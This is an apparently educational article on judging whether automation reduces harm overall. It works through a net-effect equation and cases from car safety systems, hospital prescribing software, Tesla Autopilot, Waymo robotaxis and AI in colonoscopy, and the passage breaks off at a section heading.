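# How to measure whether automation reduces harm overall when it removes some errors and adds others

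## What it means for automation to trade one kind of error for another

A machine that takes over part of a person's job usually removes some of the person's mistakes and adds new ones. People in road safety and medicine have long had to ask whether this reduces harm overall, and the same question now comes up for AI systems that do the work of clerks, programmers and advisers. It is often hard to answer because the old and new mistakes differ in how often they happen, how much damage they do, and who notices them.

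Automatic emergency braking, which applies a car's brakes when a crash ahead looks imminent, is a simple example. Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, compared police-reported crashes in 22 US states for cars that had the braking system plus a collision warning and for the same models without them. The equipped cars hit the vehicle in front 50% less often but were hit from behind 20% more often, probably because a car that brakes hard gives the driver behind less time to react.

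The hospital case concerns warfarin, a blood thinner, and an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely when a patient takes both. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania changed the hospital's ordering software so that an alert blocked the combination unless the clinician went through a deliberately inconvenient step to confirm it. Penn Medicine, the university's medical center, reported that clinicians dropped the order after 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the comparison group. But four patients were late getting a drug they needed. Although none of them came to harm, the university's review board ended the trial after six months.

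### The terms

The *failure profile* of a person or system is the kinds of error it makes, with how often each occurs and how much harm it does. Westbrook, Reckmann and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates*, worked one out for two hospitals in Sydney. Pharmacists from outside the hospitals read the medication charts before and after prescribing moved from paper to software. On the three wards that changed over, the errors per admission were these:

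| Kind of error | On paper | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural (unclear, incomplete or improper orders) | 3.03 | 0.25 |
| Clinical (wrong drug, wrong dose and the like) | 1.02 | 1.39 |
| All errors | 4.06 | 1.64 |
| Serious errors, of either kind | 0.25 | 0.14 |

The rise in the second row was statistically clear on only one of the three wards, but seen alone it would make the software look like a mistake. The software's design contributed to 358 of the 1,029 errors that remained, for instance when a doctor picked an unsuitable drug listed next to the likely choice on a drop-down menu. Only 11 of those 358 were serious. Much of the fall in serious errors was in the procedural row, so some of those untidy paper orders had been dangerous.

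All four rows are *process measures*, which count errors or correct steps, not injuries, illness or deaths. Even the "serious" row is based on pharmacists' judgment of the harm an error did or could have done.

A *confidence interval* is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. On one ward, total errors fell by 66.1% (interval 53.9% to 78.3%), so chance is a poor explanation. On a ward that stayed on paper, they fell by 12.8%, but the interval ran from a 41.1% fall to a 15.5% rise, which is compatible with no change.

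The study included paper wards to guard against *confounding*, a difference between the compared groups, other than the system, that also changes the outcome. A new national paper chart came into use during the study, and the rate of wrong-time errors doubled on the paper wards. Westbrook and colleagues attributed the increase to the chart. A hospital that introduced software in the same months, without paper wards for comparison, could easily have blamed the software.

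The *human baseline* is the rate of harm when people do the same task under the same conditions without the system. Cicchino used the crash rate of the same car models without the optional equipment. *Exposure* is the amount of activity in which harm could occur, such as miles driven, patients seen or tasks done. Cicchino counted it in years of insured vehicle use. The *net effect* is harm prevented minus harm added, with both measured on the same scale over the same amount of activity.

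Subtracting the 20% increase in being struck from the 50% decrease in striking others gives the net effect of emergency braking only if cars without the system strike and get struck equally often. Suppose a thousand such cars strike another vehicle 10 times a year and get struck 10 times. The system would change those numbers to 5 and 12, which is three fewer crashes. If a thousand cars with more careful drivers strike 4 times and get struck 12 times, the same percentages give 2 and 14.4, slightly more crashes than before. Reducing one kind of crash doesn't always increase the other. In the same study, cars with the warning alone struck others 27% less often and were struck 13% less often.

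### Systems that assist and systems that take over

"Automation" covers systems that leave very different jobs to the human. *Driver assistance* means features that warn, brake or steer while a human driver remains responsible. An *automated driving system* does all the driving under set conditions without human supervision.

Engineers use a finer scale, set out in SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), with six levels from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation). At Levels 1 and 2, the car helps with speed, steering or both, but the person is still the driver, even with their feet off the pedals, according to the chart in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) describes the remaining levels in *Waymo's driverless cars crash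 less often than people* (2026). A Level 3 car drives itself in specified conditions, but someone must be ready to take over when prompted. Level 4, the level of Waymo's robotaxis, needs no human supervision under certain conditions. No Level 5 car exists. Emergency braking and stability control fall outside SAE International's classification because they step in only for a moment, but they count as driver assistance in the broad sense used here.

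The comparison depends on whether the automation assists a driver or replaces one. With driver assistance, errors come from the car and driver together, so a feature can work exactly as designed and still add crashes if the driver stops paying attention. IIHS warns that supervising a Level 2 system is monotonous and that many drivers trust it too much. With an automated driving system, the comparison is between the machine and human drivers on the same roads.

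Nearly all the hospital systems belong in the same category as driver assistance. In *computerized order entry*, clinicians place orders electronically, and the orders go straight to the people who must carry them out (*Computerized Provider Order Entry*, 2019, from PSNet, the patient-safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality). At a minimum, this makes orders legible and complete. *Clinical decision support* is software that gives clinicians alerts, checks or advice about a particular patient, such as a warning that the patient is allergic to the drug being ordered. Hospitals usually run the two together, which makes it hard to tell which of them caused a change.

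### Errors of omission and commission

An error of omission is a failure to notice or do something, while an error of commission is a wrong action or the acceptance of wrong advice. PSNet's *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019) gives the examples of a doctor who forgets to order clot prevention after a joint replacement (omission) and one who orders an excessive dose (commission). Decision support can prevent both kinds of error, but it can also cause them when people stop checking for themselves.

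In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka defined omission and commission errors more narrowly for people who work with automated aids. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid missed it, and a commission error is following the aid without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Skitka had 80 students do a simulated flight task with 100 events that required a response. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

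Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, while students with it missed 2.44. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they knew that their gauges were always right and the aid was not. They still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for the unaided students.

That lead combines a gain of about 11.2 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right with a loss of about 6.2 on the 12 where it failed. If students had relied on the aid to the same degree, the advantage would have disappeared once it failed on about 20 events in 100. So an aid can make people clearly worse at catching its failures and still be worth having, provided the failures are rare enough and no more harmful than the errors it prevents.

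Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found a similar pattern with 120 medical students near the end of their degrees. Each simulated case contained one dangerous prescription. Students missed it in 49% of cases without alerts, 8% with a correct alert, and 78% when the software failed to flag it. When the software raised a false alarm about a safe drug, students withheld the drug in 64% of cases. Correct alerts cut the total number of errors by 58.8%, and incorrect alerts raised it by 86.6%. Neither figure is a net effect, because the researchers chose how often the alerts would be wrong. A hospital would have to measure the net effect with its own software and with doctors more experienced than these students.

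### The net-effect equation

The net effect is a sum over kinds of error. For each kind, take the change in its rate and multiply it by the harm per event; add up the results and multiply by exposure:

$$N = E \sum_i (b_i - s_i)\, h_i$$

Here $b_i$ is the rate of error $i$ in the human baseline, $s_i$ is its rate with the system, $h_i$ is the average harm it causes per occurrence, and $E$ is exposure. A positive $N$ means the system prevents more harm than it adds.

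A hypothetical hospital writes 100,000 prescriptions a year and measures harm in extra days patients spend in bed. Rates are per 10,000 prescriptions.

| Kind of error | Rate on paper | Rate with software | Extra days per error | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable order | 40 | 0 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Wrong dose | 10 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Wrong drug picked from a menu | 1 | 4 | 5 | −15 |
| All | 51 | 10 | | 1 |

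Errors fall by four-fifths, and the software saves one day per 10,000 prescriptions, or ten days a year. If a wrong drug added six days instead of five, the software would instead add two days per 10,000 prescriptions, or twenty days a year. Whether the software reduces harm overall therefore depends on how much harm the rarest error in the table does, and a hospital would know least about that error.

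Something similar happened with red-light cameras, which photograph cars that run a red light. The Federal Highway Administration's *Safety Evaluation of Red-Light Cameras* (2005) covered 132 camera sites in seven US jurisdictions. These sites had 379 fewer right-angle crashes and 375 more rear-end crashes than expected without cameras, so the two changes nearly cancel by count. But rear-end crashes injured people much less often. Based on the average cost of each crash type and severity, right-angle crashes cost $18.5 million less than expected and rear-end crashes cost $5.9 million more. With all other crashes included, the saving was about $39,000 per site per year, or about $50,000 if crashes without injury are left out.

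The equation leaves out two complications. First, the harm per event may change. In two of the seven jurisdictions, the remaining right-angle crashes looked slightly more severe than before, and the Federal Highway Administration estimated that this shift, if real, could reduce the total saving by about $4 million. Second, the net effect depends on when and where it is measured. IIHS's *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras* (2025) puts the rise in rear-end crashes with the same cameras at 21% if no car has emergency braking and 14% if every car has it.

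### Why neither half of the ledger is enough

A list of new failures gives only some of the $s_i$. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, publishes such a list. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance, but not how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. The list also can't include the crashes that a system prevented. NHTSA cautions that the counts are not adjusted for exposure, and that companies whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes because they learn of more. A longer list can therefore mean a worse system, a bigger fleet or better record-keeping.

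The Pennsylvania trial has the same gap. For the alert, it reported whether clinicians reordered the drug within ten minutes, but not how many bleeds the alert prevented. The board may well have been right to be cautious about four delayed treatments, but without a count of prevented bleeds, nobody can say whether the alert did more good than harm.

A fall in the old errors doesn't prove a benefit either. PSNet cites a pooled analysis in which order entry made prescribing errors 48% less likely, but notes that its effect on injuries from drugs is less clear. The prevented errors may have been mostly harmless, and other errors happen later, when a pharmacist dispenses the drug or a nurse gives it. New errors can also cause harm that a count of the old ones would miss. Han, Carcillo and Venkataraman (2005), in *Unexpected increased mortality after implementation*, found higher mortality at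 one hospital after it installed order entry. Similarly, antilock brakes reduced collisions on wet roads, but run-off-road crashes went up.

### The steps of an evaluation

A sound evaluation has to fill in every term of the equation and then ask how far to trust the result. The order of work is the same for a braking system and for an AI agent:

1. Find the errors that the new system introduces, including the ones nobody thought to count.
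2. Put old and new errors on one scale of harm.
3. Choose the human baseline: which people, doing which task, under which conditions.
4. Measure exposure, in the same units for both sides of the comparison.
5. Separate the system's effect from other differences between the groups.
6. Work out how much data a reliable answer needs, and how long it will take to collect.

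## Finding the errors a new system introduces

A hospital or carmaker knows which errors it wants a new system to remove, but it has no list of the errors the system will add. Reporting forms have no category for these new errors, and the people who run into them may blame bad luck or their own clumsiness. Evaluators find them by interviewing and watching users, having experts check the system's output, collecting incident reports and investigating accidents. These methods turn up different errors, and most of them can't be used to estimate how often the errors occur.

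### Asking and watching the users

Ross Koppel, a sociologist, began interviewing junior doctors at a 750-bed American teaching hospital to study stress and the causes of prescribing mistakes. The hospital had used computerized order entry since 1997, and published studies reported that such systems cut medication errors by up to 81%. Koppel was not looking for software errors, but the software came up in the interviews as a possible cause of mistakes.

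Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005) followed this up in *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors*. They ran five focus groups, interviewed nurses, senior doctors and the heads of pharmacy and technology, shadowed 16 doctors and nurses, and watched pharmacists check orders. They then put some of the problems they found into a questionnaire for the junior doctors who regularly ordered drugs on the system, and 261 of them (88%) filled it in.

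The result was a list of 22 ways in which the software made medication errors more likely. One came from the ordering screen, which showed drugs in the sizes the pharmacy stocked, so a drug that patients normally take in doses of 20 or 30 mg might appear as 10 mg. Some doctors mistook the size on the screen for the usual or lowest effective dose. In the survey, 73% said they had used the screen in the past three months to work out a low dose of a drug they seldom prescribed.

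Another problem left patients without antibiotics. Approval for an antibiotic generally ran out after three days unless a doctor renewed it, and on the second day a reminder sticker went onto the patient's paper chart. Doctors now ordered drugs mainly from the electronic chart, so they missed the sticker. In three months, 83% of the doctors had seen an unintended gap in a patient's treatment. Doctors could also double a dose by accident, because entering a new order and canceling the old one were separate tasks. Seeing all of one patient's drugs could take 20 screens, which made the old order hard to spot.

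The errors in these cases came from how doctors used the screen and from what the hospital had left on paper. The software didn't malfunction, the stock sizes were correct, and the sticker was on the chart, so a test of the software alone would probably have missed the errors.

Koppel and colleagues asked doctors how often they met a risky situation, but did not count harm, such as patients getting the wrong drug. They also did not compare the system with paper, and they acknowledged both limits. Pharmacists checked every order and rejected about 4%, so they must have caught some of the mistakes. The percentages of doctors reporting a risk can't be converted into numbers of errors, because ten doctors may notice the same lapsed antibiotic. In the abstract, the researchers conclude that the risks occur weekly or more often, which is a stronger claim than the data support. For the eight risks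 in the survey table, only 22% to 55% of doctors reported meeting them at least a few times a week.

Supporters of hospital software also objected that the system dated from the late 1960s and that the one hospital in the study no longer used it, American Medical News (2005) reported. Carolyn Clancy, who headed the federal agency that funded the work, cautioned in *Patient Safety/Quality* that one hospital's experience with one product may not carry over to others. These are good reasons not to expect the same 22 problems elsewhere, but other systems can still introduce errors. Westbrook and colleagues later found that two other commercial systems had design-related errors of their own.

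### Expert review and incident reports

Westbrook and colleagues had pharmacists review charts, which gave a count of errors per admission that Koppel's interviews could not. The pharmacists read charts whether or not anyone had complained, so they could find errors that the wards had overlooked. But chart reviewers see only what was recorded. A chart may show that an antibiotic stopped on the third day but not that a sticker went unread, and a sensible order entered for the wrong patient can look normal.

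Incident reports cost less, because staff write them as part of their job. They are good for learning that an error exists. In *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports*, reviewers often found orders that never reached the right place, wrong doses and duplicate orders. They could assign a cause in only 403 instances (31%), because the reports varied so much in format and quality. The number of reports also depends on whether people notice an error, have time to write it up and fear blame. Databases of AI incidents, which rely heavily on press coverage, share this weakness.

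Compulsory reports, such as those NHTSA requires after certain crashes, partly solve this problem. The agency's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot used more than 500 of them, along with much more detailed data from the cars.

### Crash investigation: Tesla's Autopilot

Autopilot is a Level 2 system that steers within the lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead. The regulator began looking into it after Teslas hit emergency vehicles at the roadside. In NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the document that closed the investigation known as EA22-002, the agency summarized its review of 956 crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was on. Investigators set 489 aside because the data were too thin, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. They sorted the other 467 into three types:

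| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to react to | 211 |
| The car left the road in slippery conditions | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver unintentionally switched off the automatic steering | 111 |

The last type of crash can't happen in an ordinary car. A firm enough tug on the wheel turned off the automatic steering but left the cruise control on, so the car held its speed with nobody steering. Investigators studied 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened less than five seconds after the tug.

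NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the driver could have seen the hazard before impact in the 109 frontal crashes with good enough data. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 where it was visible for ten seconds or more. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers about 480 feet in five seconds. Only eight crashes gave the driver less than two seconds. Investigators could reconstruct the driver's response in 135 incidents. These drivers had satisfied Tesla's own checks that they were paying attention, but 82% braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all.

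NHTSA concluded that Autopilot led drivers to trust it more than was justified, given how weakly it monitored them. The agency linked driver misuse of the system to at least 13 fatal crashes. In December 2023, Tesla recalled every model with Autopilot, about two million cars, to strengthen the warnings. When NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened another to see whether the recall had worked.

None of this gives a crash rate. Tesla learns of crashes from its cars, which need a phone signal and an undamaged antenna to report them. For the most part, it receives data only when an airbag or a similar device has fired. According to NHTSA, airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that police record. If Autopilot crashes are similar, a rate based on Tesla's data would leave out about four in five. Comparing manufacturers is also hard, because most of Tesla's competitors learn of crashes mainly when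 customers file claims.

The figures on late braking also need care, because drivers who react in time mostly don't crash. Any collection of frontal crashes, with or without automation, will therefore include many drivers who reacted late. To show how much Autopilot added to late braking, investigators would need the same figures for Teslas that the driver was steering, which the published analysis doesn't include. It also leaves out the crashes that Autopilot or a supervising driver prevented. NHTSA had enough evidence to call the design defective, which requires a mechanism and a pattern of avoidable crashes, but showing a net effect requires more evidence.

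### Failures that crash statistics miss

Crash statistics leave out errors that don't end in a crash, even if luck kept people safe. Waymo's driverless cars have made several such errors since 2025, and each came to light in a different way.

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such buses and then drove on while children were still boarding or getting off. Waymo gave the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had long had a feature that kept them from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August, an unrelated software change improved how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Combined with the older feature, this change meant that a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was holding the bus up, and move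 off.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known school-bus violation on September 22. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and every car had a fix by November 17. By then, police or school officials had issued 12 citations, and no car had hit anyone. But the violations continued, which weakens an otherwise fairly good record of finding and correcting a new error. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA said most of the incidents it knew of came after the fix. In November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars to find out why. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026.

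One of the later cases had a different cause. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No," and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reported that Waymo's chief safety officer said he is confident that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are. He may be right, but a list of Waymo's violations isn't enough to tell.

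Driverless cars have also obstructed emergency crews. After a mass shooting in Austin on March 1, 2026, a Waymo car stopped in the middle of a street and forced an ambulance to take another route. Four or five more Waymos then sat at an intersection with ambulances backing up behind them. Police and firefighters tried for several minutes to wave them on, but failed until someone reached Waymo's remote staff. The Austin Chronicle, which reported officials' accounts of the night, also described a car that had reversed over a fire hose the previous October and got stuck when the hose filled with water. City officials said the first blockage on the night of the shooting did not affect patient care. If a similar delay caused a death, however, the death certificate would list a gunshot or a heart attack as the cause, and no crash database would connect the death to a car.

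Failures can also hit a whole fleet at once, which rarely happens with human drivers. When the power failed across much of San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo cars stalled at intersections around the city. In at least one case, emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes to reach the company, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked less like a software failure than a lack of capacity to help so many cars at once. He asked what would have happened in an earthquake. An average rate per mile is a poor measure of this kind of risk because the harm depends on how many cars stop together and what else is happening in the city.

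In July 2026 the regulator, NHTSA, wrote to every developer of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews, and rejected the idea that emergency scenes were rare "edge cases" (NHTSA, 2026). The letter gave no count of incidents, and Axios (2026) noted that the agency had not opened a formal investigation. California has since introduced penalties for companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, as Moon (2026) reported in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. Counting those penalties would miss shorter delays, such as an ambulance held up for two or three minutes.

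The next errors appeared on freeways. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars whose software could fail to recognize construction zones and closed ramps, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). Between October 1 and November 9, 11 more incidents occurred in closed lanes. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo soon withdrew from freeways nationwide. According to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), it then recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. The other recall that day was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police signaled by hand. In April, an Austin police lieutenant had told the city that officers had seen driverless cars struggle with human traffic control since July 2023, though he was speaking of driverless cars in general.

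Waymo reported no collisions from the freeway incidents or the school-bus fault, so these failures don't contradict its claim, which Rivers also mentions, that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. They show that a crash rate captures only some of the ways a system fails. Information about the others often came from bystanders with no role in any evaluation, such as school districts with cameras on their buses, ambulance crews and traffic police. Austin's public list of driverless-car incidents had reached 248 entries by spring 2026, but it relies on people submitting reports, which nobody independently verifies.

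### Why people supervise reliable machines badly

The Autopilot drivers and the remote assistant in Michigan were both supposed to catch the machine's mistakes. Designers often count on people in this role as a safeguard. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge drew on industrial control rooms and aircraft cockpits to explain why they tend to fail.

Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who in practice must watch the machine and take over when it can't handle a situation. Research on vigilance has found that even motivated people can't keep their attention for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Taking over requires practiced skill and an up-to-date sense of what the process is doing, and the operator loses both by not doing the work. Takeovers also happen in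 unusual situations, which need more skill than the routine work did. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may therefore need the most investment in training their operators.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. As automation did more of the task, people performed better and had less work to do while it functioned properly, but they performed worse when it failed, and they had a poorer grasp of the situation. These losses were most likely once the automation went beyond analyzing information and began to choose what to do. In experiments, failures have to happen often enough for researchers to measure them. Real failures of a good system are much rarer, so people supervising one may well do worse.

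The share of errors that get past both machine and human depends on how often people miss the errors the machine fails to flag. Suppose prescribing software fails to flag one dangerous prescription in ten. Lyell and colleagues found a miss rate of 49% among students working without alerts and 78% among students whose software failed to flag the danger. A designer who assumes that doctors stay as alert as the first group would expect 4.9% of all dangerous prescriptions to get past both the software and the doctor, but the higher rate gives 7.8%. The human check still helps, but much less than its performance without the software suggests.

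Loss of skill is harder to see because it stays hidden while the system is running. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for it in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), which studied four Polish centers that had begun using AI to point out possible growths on the video during a colonoscopy. The centers used the AI on some days and not on others, so the researchers could check how well the doctors did without it. In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the next three months, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without the AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

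Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the drop, but confounding might. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so doctors may have been tired or hurried. Three months is also a short time for experienced specialists to lose a skill. Even with the AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they had it. If the AI helps at all, something else probably changed too, perhaps the workload or the mix of patients. The study had no comparison centers that went without AI throughout, like the paper wards in the study by Westbrook and colleagues. It is therefore weak evidence of how much skill doctors lose, though still a good reason to measure unaided skill elsewhere.

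### Building the list and keeping it current

No single method would have found all the errors described so far, so an evaluator needs to combine them. Before launch, the work could go like this:

1. Follow people through the task as they do it now, including the informal parts, such as a pharmacist's phone call or a driver's glance at a police officer. For each step, ask what would happen if the system did it wrongly, too late, for the wrong person or not at all.
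2. Feed the system dangerous cases on purpose, alone and in combination. Waymo's cars handled school buses acceptably until two features interacted.
3. Plant failures for the human supervisors and measure how many they catch after hours of normal running, when they have stopped expecting any.
4. Record how often the old errors occur and how well people do the task unaided. Once everyone uses the system, it's too late to find out.
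5. For each error on the list, write down who would see it happen and where they would record it.

The last step is easy to skip, and it shows in advance which errors the planned statistics will miss. For driverless cars and hospital order entry, the list might begin like this:

| Error | Who would see it | Where it would appear |
|---|---|---|
| The car hits another vehicle | Passengers, police, the company | Crash reports |
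| The car passes a stopped school bus | The bus driver | Bus camera footage and citations |
| The car delays an ambulance | The ambulance crew | A dispatch log, if anywhere |
| The doctor copies too low a dose from the screen | Perhaps a pharmacist | The pharmacy's record of rejected orders |
| An antibiotic lapses unnoticed | The next doctor to check | Usually nowhere |

If the last column is empty for an error, someone has to set up a way to record that error before launch, such as an agreement with the ambulance service to log delays.

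After launch, evaluators should spend time where people use the system and ask open questions, because a questionnaire can only cover errors that its author has already thought of. In Relias Media's *Study*, Koppel advised hospital managers to go to the floor and find out why people use the system the way they do. Experts should also check a random sample of the output, including cases that nobody complained about. Incident reports can reveal new kinds of error, but evaluators shouldn't treat the number of reports as an error rate.

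The evaluator should go through the list again after every substantial update, because an update can introduce new errors, as Waymo's August 2025 release did. The evaluator should also keep counting an error after a fix is released, if possible using a source the company doesn't control. In Austin that source was the school district, which told Waymo that its updates were "not working as intended" about a year before the regulator opened its inquiry into the fix.

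## Putting old and new errors on one scale

A missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy are both errors, but few people would count them equally. Evaluators therefore choose a common unit, such as deaths, crashes or dollars, and convert every error into it. The choice of unit can determine whether automation appears to reduce harm overall, as the history of antilock brakes shows.

### Antilock brakes

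When a driver brakes hard on a slippery road, the wheels can lock. If the front wheels lock, the car slides straight ahead however the driver steers, and if the rear wheels lock, it can spin. Antilock brakes sense that a wheel is about to lock, then release and reapply the brake on that wheel many times a second, so the driver can brake hard and still steer.

Antilock brakes did very well in track tests that NHTSA ran in Ohio between 1988 and 1991 (Kahane and Dang, 2009, *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*). In 494 emergency stops in a straight line with the system on, no vehicle swung out of line. With the system off, vehicles swung out of line on every surface, including in 72 of 88 stops on one very slippery coating. Antilock brakes also shortened the typical stop by 5% on dry concrete and 14% on ordinary wet pavement. They lengthened it by 28% on gravel, where locked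 wheels stop a car sooner by pushing up a heap of stones.

In the first years of crash data, Kahane (1994), in *Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Antilock Brake Systems for Passenger Cars*, found that cars with the brakes had 28% more fatal crashes in which the car rolled over or hit a fixed object such as a tree than the same models had just before the brakes became standard. The tests above had suggested that fewer cars would run off the road. Fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell by 27% and fatal crashes between vehicles on wet roads fell by 24%, which roughly offset the increase.

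NHTSA spent years looking for the reason. One theory was that drivers who trusted the brakes drove faster. To check, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, measured the speed of passing cars at several places in Ohio and used license plates to identify those with antilock brakes. Those cars were slightly faster at every site, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Another theory was that panicking drivers jerk the wheel, and that a car with antilock brakes follows the wheel off the road when an ordinary car would have skidded straight on. In track and simulator experiments, drivers did sometimes steer too hard, but few left the road. A telephone survey gave more support to a third theory, that drivers didn't understand the brakes. Many didn't know what the system did, and some misread how the pedal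 feels when the system is working, whereas the test-track drivers had been experts who knew to keep pressing.

Kahane and Dang returned to the question with data from 1995 to 2007. Their results came 24 years after the first cars with modern antilock brakes as standard equipment. They had data on 38,251 cars in fatal crashes, about ten times as many as in 1994. The table applies their estimates for passenger cars to their crash counts, scaled to 1,000 cars involved in fatal crashes. The ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

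| Type of fatal crash | Cars involved, without antilock brakes | Effect of the brakes | Change in cars involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car runs off the road | 248 | Up 9% (3% to 15%) | +21 |
| Car hits a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | 87 | Down 13% (5% to 20%) | −11 |
| Driver at fault in a collision with another vehicle | 318 | Down 4% (8% fall to 1% rise) | −12 |
| Other crashes the brakes might affect | 63 | Down about 8% | −5 |
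| Crashes the brakes should not affect | 284 | None, by assumption | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | Down 1% (4% fall to 2% rise) | −7 |

The last column uses unrounded percentages, and about 7% of the cars in the "without" group had the brakes. In fatal crashes, cars run off the road almost three times as often as they hit a pedestrian or cyclist, so the 9% rise in the first type adds nearly twice as many crashes as the 13% fall in the second removes.

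The increase in run-off-road crashes had shrunk from 28% to 9% since the early 1990s, apparently because drivers had learned something. Better hardware is a less likely reason, since newer cars had about the same increase as older ones. But on wet, snowy or icy roads, where the brakes come on most often, the increase was still 34% (interval 20% to 50%). Kahane and Dang wrote that they still had no convincing explanation, but they could work out the net effect without one.

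### Counting deaths or counting crashes

Antilock brakes look much better if the unit is all crashes that police record. Kahane and Dang estimate that total crashes fell by 6% in cars (interval 4% to 8%) and by 8% in light trucks and vans (3% to 11%). Crashes with nonfatal injuries fell by about as much. Fatal crashes in light trucks and vans rose by 1% (interval from a 4% fall to a 6% rise).

The brakes have a different mix of effects in everyday crashes than in fatal ones. Among all car crashes, at-fault collisions with another vehicle fell by 17%, compared with 4% among fatal crashes. On wet, snowy or icy roads, they fell by 37%. Crashes off the road rose by only 1%. The brakes therefore clearly work if the measure is crashes, but make no measurable difference if it is deaths.

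Counting crashes treats a dented bumper the same as a death, while counting only deaths ignores injuries as serious as a broken spine. Deaths are also rarer, so the estimated effect on them is less certain relative to the size of effect that would matter. The interval for fatal crashes in cars includes both a 4% fall, which would save many lives across a country, and a 2% rise, which most people would consider a good reason not to fit the brakes.

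### Adding stability control

*Electronic stability control* compares where the driver is steering with where the car is going, and brakes individual wheels to correct any difference. It can act even if the driver does nothing, whereas antilock brakes work only when the driver presses the pedal. NHTSA's 2007 evaluation, which Kahane and Dang use, estimated a 36% fall in fatal run-off-road crashes for cars that already had antilock brakes.

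Because that estimate starts from cars with antilock brakes, the two effects multiply. For every 100 fatal run-off-road crashes without either system, antilock brakes raise the number to 109, and stability control then removes 36% of the 109:

$$1.09 \times (1 - 0.36) \approx 0.70$$

The two systems together therefore cut these crashes by about 30%. By the same method, all fatal crashes in cars fall by 15% and all crashes by 14%. In light trucks and vans, which roll over more easily, fatal run-off-road crashes fall by 68%. Kahane and Dang caution that the stability control figures are early, from crashes up to 2004.

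Antilock brakes and stability control are plainly worth having together, but their combined 15% reduction in fatal crashes doesn't show that antilock brakes alone reduce deaths. Antilock brakes contribute about one percentage point of it. Judging the two together is fair here because stability control uses the antilock components, so a carmaker can't easily offer it without them.

Bundling is harder to defend when the parts can be separated. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, describe a hypothetical automated car with 10% fewer deaths than the average car on the road. All the gain comes from its automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack, and switching on the computer driver makes the same car more dangerous. They call this a *risk subsidy*. A buyer could have the emergency braking without the computer driver,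 so the evaluator should estimate the effect of each separately.

### An exchange rate between missed cases and false alarms

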